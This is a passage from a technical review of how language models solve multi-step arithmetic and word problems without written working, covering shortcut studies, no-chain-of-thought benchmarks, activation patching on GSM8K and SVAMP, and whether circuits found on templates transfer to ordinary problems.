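Within this limit, a network can learn to carry out several dependent steps in one pass. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on chained sums. For example, given a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, the model must answer 16 for c without writing a or d. Following iGSM, they did all arithmetic modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23), so every number fits into one token.

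The training problems had one to five steps, with the equations in the order a solver would use them. The researchers excluded test problems that began with the same two or more steps as a training problem, so the model could not rely on remembered intermediate results. It solved every test problem with up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. Unlike Phi-3.5 on problems with extra clauses, it had learned a procedure that also worked on longer problems than those it was trained on.

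When each template appeared in training with only one set of variable names, the model failed on the same templates with new names. Two sets per template were enough for it to succeed. A model may therefore need to see names vary before it learns to ignore them.

Three experiments indicate that the trained model worked through the chain one step at a time. In the first, Lin and colleagues changed the first number and patched the internal states at each layer and position. Patching had an effect mainly at the end of each equation, and at deeper layers for later equations, as expected if the model uses each result to compute the next.

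The second experiment tested what information was moving. One replacement for the first two equations, a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10, changed a but left d at 15. The other, a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4, also changed d, to 9. Patching had an effect during the first two steps in both cases, but from the third step on, the effect faded if d had stayed the same. The later steps evidently used the value of d rather than the numbers that produced it.

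In the third, the researchers limited how far back each token could attend. Each equation takes six tokens. When each token could attend to only six tokens, including itself, the model could no longer solve five-step problems. Its accuracy recovered quickly once tokens could attend to the result of the previous equation.

A model that does seven steps in 12 layers has fewer than two layers for each step. Llama-3 8B used far more layers for a single word problem, but it had to interpret a story first, and its training covered much more than short sums.

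### Shuffled equations and subtracted variables

The small model's task was unusually easy because each equation used the result of the one before it, so the model never had to search for a variable. The facts in word problems often come in a less convenient order, so Lin and colleagues trained another model on the same kind of problems with the equations shuffled.

This model solved all two-step problems, but only 83% of those with three steps, 53% with four and 37% with five when the equations came in random order. Putting them in the right order at test time hardly helped, raising accuracy on five-step problems to 43%. The model had not learned a step-by-step procedure that it could use when the equations were in order.

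Most of its errors were on problems in which a variable is subtracted. Suppose a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b. A solver can find c without working out a or b, by adding and subtracting the numbers as they appear: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second equation is b = 3 − a, this shortcut fails because the 6 and the 2 now have to be subtracted. The answer becomes −1, or 22 modulo 23.

On five-step problems with the steps in the right order, the model was 92% accurate when no step subtracted a variable from a number, 20% when one step did and 4% when two did. Guessing among 23 possible answers would also give about 4%.

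A shortage of training examples cannot explain the fall from 92% to 20%. A quarter of the steps that contained a variable subtracted it. A five-step problem has four steps containing a variable, so about 42% of the training problems had exactly one subtracted variable and 32% had none. The model was less accurate on problems with one subtracted variable, even though they were more common in training. The model trained on ordered equations had subtracted variables just as often in its training data, and its accuracy varied only slightly with their number.

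Patching the internal states of a larger model also supported the shortcut. Only the states at the numbers and at the output affected the answer, unless a variable was subtracted, in which case the state at that variable also affected it.

More training reduced the problem considerably. Lin and colleagues took a larger GPT-2, already trained on ordinary text, and trained it on twice as many templates. On ordered five-step problems, it was 97% accurate with two subtracted variables, 89% with three and 25% with all four. Training on ten times as many five-step templates raised the last figure to 47%. The researchers conclude that more data does not fix the underlying flaw. But a model that only chained the numbers would fail as soon as one variable was subtracted, so this one must have learned something better, such as keeping track of which signs to reverse. Only 1 in 256 of the five-step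 training problems had four subtracted variables, which may account for some of the remaining errors.

### The same weakness in large models

Lin and colleagues then gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and told them to answer immediately. These problems used ordinary arithmetic, with every result between 0 and 22. All four models did much worse when variables were subtracted, and the order of the equations mattered less.

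The effect also appeared in simple word problems. In one, A has 4 + 14 apples, C has 12 fewer than A, and S has 6 minus the number C has, so S has 0. The table shows percent accuracy when the statements are in order.

| Model | No subtracted variable | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 47 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 79 | 35 |

Patching one-step word problems left open whether a model represents the structure of a subtraction or only a cue to subtract, and these scores bear on that question. A model that had only the cue and took the quantities in the order they appeared would do well in the first column and badly in the others. GPT-4o and Claude partly fit that description, but 28% and 35% are well above what guessing would give, so the models sometimes got the order right.

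The number of steps alone is a misleading measure of GPT-4o's ability. The model did better on nine-step problems with equations in order and no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two subtracted variables. These nine-step problems only require adding and subtracting a list of numbers, not calculating nine results in sequence.

### Newer models without written working

Models have since become much better at answering without written working. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the math problems that take a person 3.5 minutes. This time had been doubling about every nine months. The figure is rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long people would need. It is also a poor measure of the number of dependent steps, since a person can spend three minutes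 on one awkward multiplication.

Questions that chain facts together control the number of steps more directly. One asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, so a model has to find the age before the element. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), GPT-4 answered 9.7% of such two-step questions correctly, while guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

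Newer models did better, especially with filler tokens. These are text without useful content placed between the question and the answer, in this case a count from 1 to 300. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Steps | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 17 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

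No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. The Gemini results are less certain because Google does not let users switch off Gemini's written reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked responses wrong if they included reasoning, but some reasoning may have gone unreported.

Filler tokens give the network more positions at which to work in parallel, but they add no layers, so they cannot lengthen the longest possible chain of dependent steps. The gains from filler tokens therefore suggest that the models had not reached the limit set by their depth.

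Repeating the question helped about as much. Opus 4.5 had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. Without worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 64.7% to 84.7% when the question appeared five times. Repetition may help because the model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so on a second reading it can process the first fact after having seen the whole question.

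Models were also better at adding several facts than at following a chain of the same length, although the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. This fits the depth limit, because a network can recall all the facts for a sum at once but must recall those in a chain one after another.

Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt contained tables of all the necessary facts and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than 75% of four-step ones. The results with tables may be the better guide to performance on word problems, which also supply their own numbers. However, the solver of a word problem still has to work out which operations to use.

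OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains from memory. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any response. One group of prompts works much like the clause series. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain city's airport is named, and the versions differ in how they identify the city:

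| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each model had 20 attempts for the first and last rows and 50 for each of the middle two. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the fall to 20% is less likely to be. Since all four versions have the same answer, Astra plainly knew the later facts and lost accuracy because it had more to work out first.

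Subramani had seen early indications that Astra could solve, without written working, math problems that take people 30 minutes, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. Subramani at first suspected contamination, but Astra's success on newly written questions made that less likely. Astra also failed some chains that a person who knew the facts could finish in under two minutes, so a long time horizon in math does not guarantee that a model can complete an equally long chain of steps.

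The cause of the improvement is unclear. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes it to greater intelligence in general. Subramani suspects the cause is Astra's looped design, in which internal states pass through the same layers more than once before the model produces a token. Looping adds depth, but Subramani estimates that Astra's total depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A second pass through the early layers may matter more than the extra depth, because it lets the model try again to recall a fact after working out which one it needs.

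## Do findings on templates hold for ordinary problems?

Most of what researchers know about how models solve word problems internally comes from short, regular problems built from templates. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found where three models choose an operation and where they calculate, but only in problems of one or two steps that the models answered in a single forward pass. The problems people write are longer and less regular. No study yet seems to have located a mechanism on templates and then tested a fixed prediction about it on such problems, although several studies from 2026 cover parts of the question.

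### How a finding can fail to carry over

A template may let a model rely on a fixed position or phrase. Patching will then locate the shortcut, such as always subtracting the second number from the first.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how much position can matter. Their prompts list items and boxes, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and then ask what one of the boxes contains. The researchers looked for the circuit that does this in Qwen2.5-7B, meaning the subset of components and connections that reproduces the behaviour. They scored it as follows:

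faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and "nothing" means that every component receives its activity from a different prompt. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1. The circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Word problems also require a model to link numbers to people and things, so a template that always asks about the first person could produce a circuit that does poorly on questions about the others.

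Averaging over a set of templates can also hide the fact that a model uses several mechanisms. Many methods for finding circuits average each connection's importance over all the examples and keep the connections that score highest. If a model solves half the examples one way and half another way, the resulting circuit will contain parts of both. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing addition problems and box questions in equal numbers. The table gives faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

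| Circuit found on | Score on additions | Score on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixture's circuit scores very well on both tasks, but 15% of its connections appear only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A high score therefore does not show that a model uses a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test and have not applied the method to word problems.

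Ordinary problems may also need steps that a template leaves out. To solve the problem about Beth's cookies, a model has to know that a dozen is 12 and use one result in the next calculation. Small models can seldom do this without written working. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of GSM8K problems with written working but 8.7% when it had to answer immediately. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 89.2% and 19.8%. A patching study that kept only the problems Llama solves immediately would discard more than 90% of GSM8K.

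### Copying states out of written working

Mehrafarin and colleagues avoided that filter by patching between two runs on the same problem. One prompt asked for step-by-step working, and the other asked for only the final number. The researchers saved the model's internal state at every token of the working, then copied one state at a time into the other run, at the same layer and at the last position of the prompt, and let the model continue writing. They repeated this for every token of the working, at every second layer and the final layer, on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

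At least one copied state led to the right answer in 99.5% of problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen. For Llama, this includes all but six of the 211 problems it got wrong when it wrote out its working. The researchers conclude that the states often contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written solution is wrong.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because each problem had so many attempts. In a sample of 100 problems, about 65,000 patches succeeded with Llama, or 650 per problem on average. Only about a quarter of all patches succeeded, so there were probably more than 2,000 attempts per problem. If each attempt had just a 0.2% chance of producing the right number by accident, and the attempts were independent, 98% of problems would have at least one accidental success. Patches of the same problem are not independent, so the figure would be lower, but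 accidents could still explain some of the recoveries.

One of the printed examples looks like such an accident. James buys birthday candles for two sons, one aged 12 and the other four years younger, and a pack of 5 candles costs $3. He needs 20 candles, which cost $12. After patching, the model wrote only "12", which is also the older son's age.

As a control, the researchers took the patches that had succeeded and replaced each copied state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still gave the right answer. Vectors that pointed partly in the original direction did better, with 67.0% success at a cosine similarity of 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so the direction of the copied state matters. But the researchers tested random vectors only where a real state had already worked. The control therefore does not show how many problems would have at least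 one success if every attempt used a random vector, which is the figure to compare with 99.5%.

### Which tokens lead to the answer

The success rate of individual patches is more informative than the share of problems with at least one success. The table shows the percentage of patches that succeed for several types of token in the working.

| Copied from | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
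| Verbs | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| People and things | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Operators, such as "+" | 18.7 | 21.5 |
| Results of calculations | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| Numbers going into calculations | 13.2 | 11.5 |

States from the first quarter of the working succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% versus 22.0% for Llama). This is surprising if the states contain the answer, because a model usually hasn't worked it out that early. Kudo and colleagues found that models computed most intermediate values only as they wrote them.

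The text that Llama wrote after patching suggests another explanation, that patching helped mainly by getting the model to write out its working. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full solution but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a number, hardly more than the 8.7% without patching. By a rough calculation, more than four fifths of the successful patches made the model write some working first. Patches from verbs were the most likely to prompt a full solution, whereas most patches from numbers produced only another number.

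Many of the copied states may therefore have carried little more than a cue to start working. The question was still in the prompt, so the model could solve it afresh. In one example, Imma feeds each of her 3 cats 60 grams of food twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. The original solution left out the number of cats and gave 6 days. The researchers copied a state from the word "need", near the start of that solution, and the model wrote a new one that began "need to find out how many days" and reached the correct answer, 2. The model seems to have made a second attempt at the problem rather than recovered a hidden solution.

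The same explanation fits another result. When the model had enough room to write, states from one layer and one relative position in the first quarter of the working were enough to solve 80% of the problems, close to the 84.6% that Llama solved with ordinary written working.

Some states from late in the working probably contain the answer. When the copied state came from the last quarter of the working and the model wrote only a number, that number was right 15.3% of the time, compared with about 9% for earlier states. But by that point the model has often already written the answer down.

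Llama's success rate was highest at layer 17 of 32, near where Cheng and colleagues saw calculation begin in a closely related model. This is weak evidence that the same mechanism is involved, because the patched model usually went on to write many more tokens. A better test would copy states from the written working for a different problem. If those states also led to correct solutions, they would be carrying a cue to work through the problem rather than information about it.

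### Attention heads on 32 SVAMP problems

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) did include states from a different problem in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They used 32 SVAMP problems and a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. One version of the prompt began with a worked solution and the other with a bare answer. Both led the model to write "The answer is", so they could compare the two runs at that point.

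They copied the outputs of individual attention heads from the working into that point in the run without working. No single head had much effect, so for each problem they picked the three most effective heads for each part of speech (nouns, verbs and so on), usually about a dozen heads in total, and copied all their outputs together.

They measured the effect with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token:

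JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is based on KL, is 0 when the two sets are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. Here the JSD compares the patched run with the run that had written working.

| Copied activations | Divergence from the run with working |
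|---|---|
| None | 0.387 |
| From the same problem | 0.242 |
| From another problem | 0.259 |
| Random | 0.402 |

Activations from a different problem produced 88% of the reduction produced by activations from the same problem. They can't have supplied the right numbers, so most of the reduction must come from something more general. Dura and colleagues see this as evidence of a reusable signal that supports reasoning. The cause could also be something simpler, such as a higher predicted probability that the next token is a number.

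A second measure depends more on the correct answer. It uses the gap between the correct token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens, and measures how much of the difference in that gap between the two original runs the patch restores. On average, the patch restored 17.8% of the difference with activations from the same problem and 9.6% with activations from another problem. Information about the particular problem evidently matters more here, but even the same-problem patch left most of the difference in place. Results also varied widely between problems. The same-problem patch raised the answer token's probability from 8% to 75% in one case and lowered it from 24% to 3% in another.

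Random activations did not bring the two runs closer together, so an arbitrary disturbance does not explain the shift. But random activations differ from anything the model normally produces. Real activations from a run that included no working would be a stronger control, because they would show whether the effect depends on the working.

The random control is a bigger problem for the claim that these heads are specifically important for reasoning. Dura and colleagues switched off the selected heads and measured how many problems the model still solved. They repeated this with heads selected by their response to random activations and with heads chosen entirely at random. The table shows accuracy in percent, and its second and third rows use the heads selected by divergence.

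| Heads switched off | With written working | Answering at once | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| Selected with real activations | 0.0 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Selected with random activations | 12.5 | 6.3 | 18.8 |
| Chosen at random | 37.5 | 15.6 | 34.4 |

With written working, switching off the first group left the model with no correct answers out of 32, and switching off the second left it with four. A difference of four problems could easily be due to chance. When the model answered at once, switching off the heads selected with random activations did slightly more damage. Both methods may simply find heads whose disturbance has a large effect on the output, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Some of the damage was to the answer's format, since the model sometimes left out the phrase that introduces the final answer.

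The researchers selected a new set of heads for every problem, using the same measure they then reported. Even in the experiment with activations from another problem, they chose the heads that worked best on the receiving problem. The study therefore does not show that a set of heads found on some problems works on others.

### Different circuits for the same computation

If a researcher finds one circuit on templates and another on ordinary problems, the model may still be doing the same thing in both cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains five words and a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers used four groups of words, ordered by how common they are in the training data, and a control group that mixed them. They extracted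 three circuits for each of the five groups from each of five Pythia models, or 75 in all.

Circuits from different groups shared between 37% and 76% of their connections, depending on the model. Circuits from repeated runs on the same group shared only slightly more, between 38% and 79%, so the differences between groups are weak evidence that models copy rare and common words differently. In the largest model, two runs on the same kind of input shared well under half their connections.

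The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections found in every group's circuit and added those found in only one group's. The added connections improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between groups also indicated that the representations were interchangeable.

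Two further experiments strengthen the result. A smaller study of verb agreement found the same pattern. The team also trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue. Their tests detected the difference in these models, which shows that the tests can detect separate mechanisms.

The Pythia study applies to mathematics only by analogy, because copying a word requires no calculation and the way a model does arithmetic may depend more on the inputs. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3-8B that respond only to results within a certain range, so different sums do use partly different neurons. The Pythia study treated each attention head and MLP as a whole, so it would have missed that kind of specialisation. Its warning about method still applies, so a researcher who finds different circuits for small and large numbers has to test each circuit on the other's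 problems before concluding that the model adds them differently.

Rai and colleagues ran such tests on variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's examples. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. Five pairs were variants of addition, all in Llama-3.1-8B. Circuits transferred in both directions in three of these pairs and in one direction in the other two. In this small sample, addition circuits transferred fairly well between variants, but the problems were bare sums rather than word problems.

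Some of the one-way failures may be noise. Rai and colleagues counted a failure when the drop in faithfulness exceeded the sampling error of their test examples. That error does not include the variation from finding the circuit again on new examples, which was large in the Pythia study. Circuit overlap was again a poor guide to transfer, with a median of 55% for pairs that transferred in one direction and 54% for pairs that transferred in both.

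### A test of transfer

A convincing test would separate finding a mechanism from testing it. The researcher would locate the mechanism on one set of templates, fix the layer, position and components to patch, and write down what the patch should do, including how often the answer must change and what result would count against the mechanism. The researcher would then apply the same patch on unseen templates, paraphrases and ordinary problems, without searching again for locations that work.

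The finding that the operation reaches the last position around layers 13 and 14 in Llama-3 8B is specific enough to test this way. In SVAMP's problems about pens, for example, Jack has 5 left if he gives Mary 3 and 11 if she gives him 3. Copying the last position's state at layer 14 from the second problem into the first should move the answer from 5 towards 11, and copying it from the first into the second should do the reverse. Both problems use the verb "gives", so a model that only associated certain verbs with addition or subtraction would fail this test. As a control, copying the state from another problem with the same operation should leave the answer unchanged.

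Longer problems require the test at each step of the written working, because the model chooses several operations in turn. Some of these problems should be newly written, since a model that remembers a GSM8K answer may not use the mechanism at all.

Problems that the model gets wrong allow a more specific prediction. If the model used the wrong operation, patching in an internal state from a correctly solved version of the problem should fix the error, provided the patch is made at the layers that carry the operation. The same patch should not help if the operation was right and the mistake was in the arithmetic. Sorting the errors into these two types before patching would prevent the researcher from fitting an explanation to each result afterwards.

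The published studies each meet some of these requirements:

| Study | Transfer to other inputs | Ordinary problems | Problems the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | States work across randomly paired templates | No | No |
| Qu and Gomes | Similar order of stages in a larger model | Templates made from GSM8K problems | Yes, with distractors |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | No, each problem has its own search | GSM8K | Yes |
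| Dura and colleagues | Activations from other problems, but heads chosen anew | 32 from SVAMP | Included, but not analysed separately |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Circuits tested on other groups of words | No | No |
| Rai and colleagues | Circuits tested on other variants | No | No |

Qu and Gomes come closest to answering this question for word problems. Their results suggest that the stages also occur in the same order outside short templates, but do not show that a patch designed on those templates would change the answers to ordinary problems as predicted.
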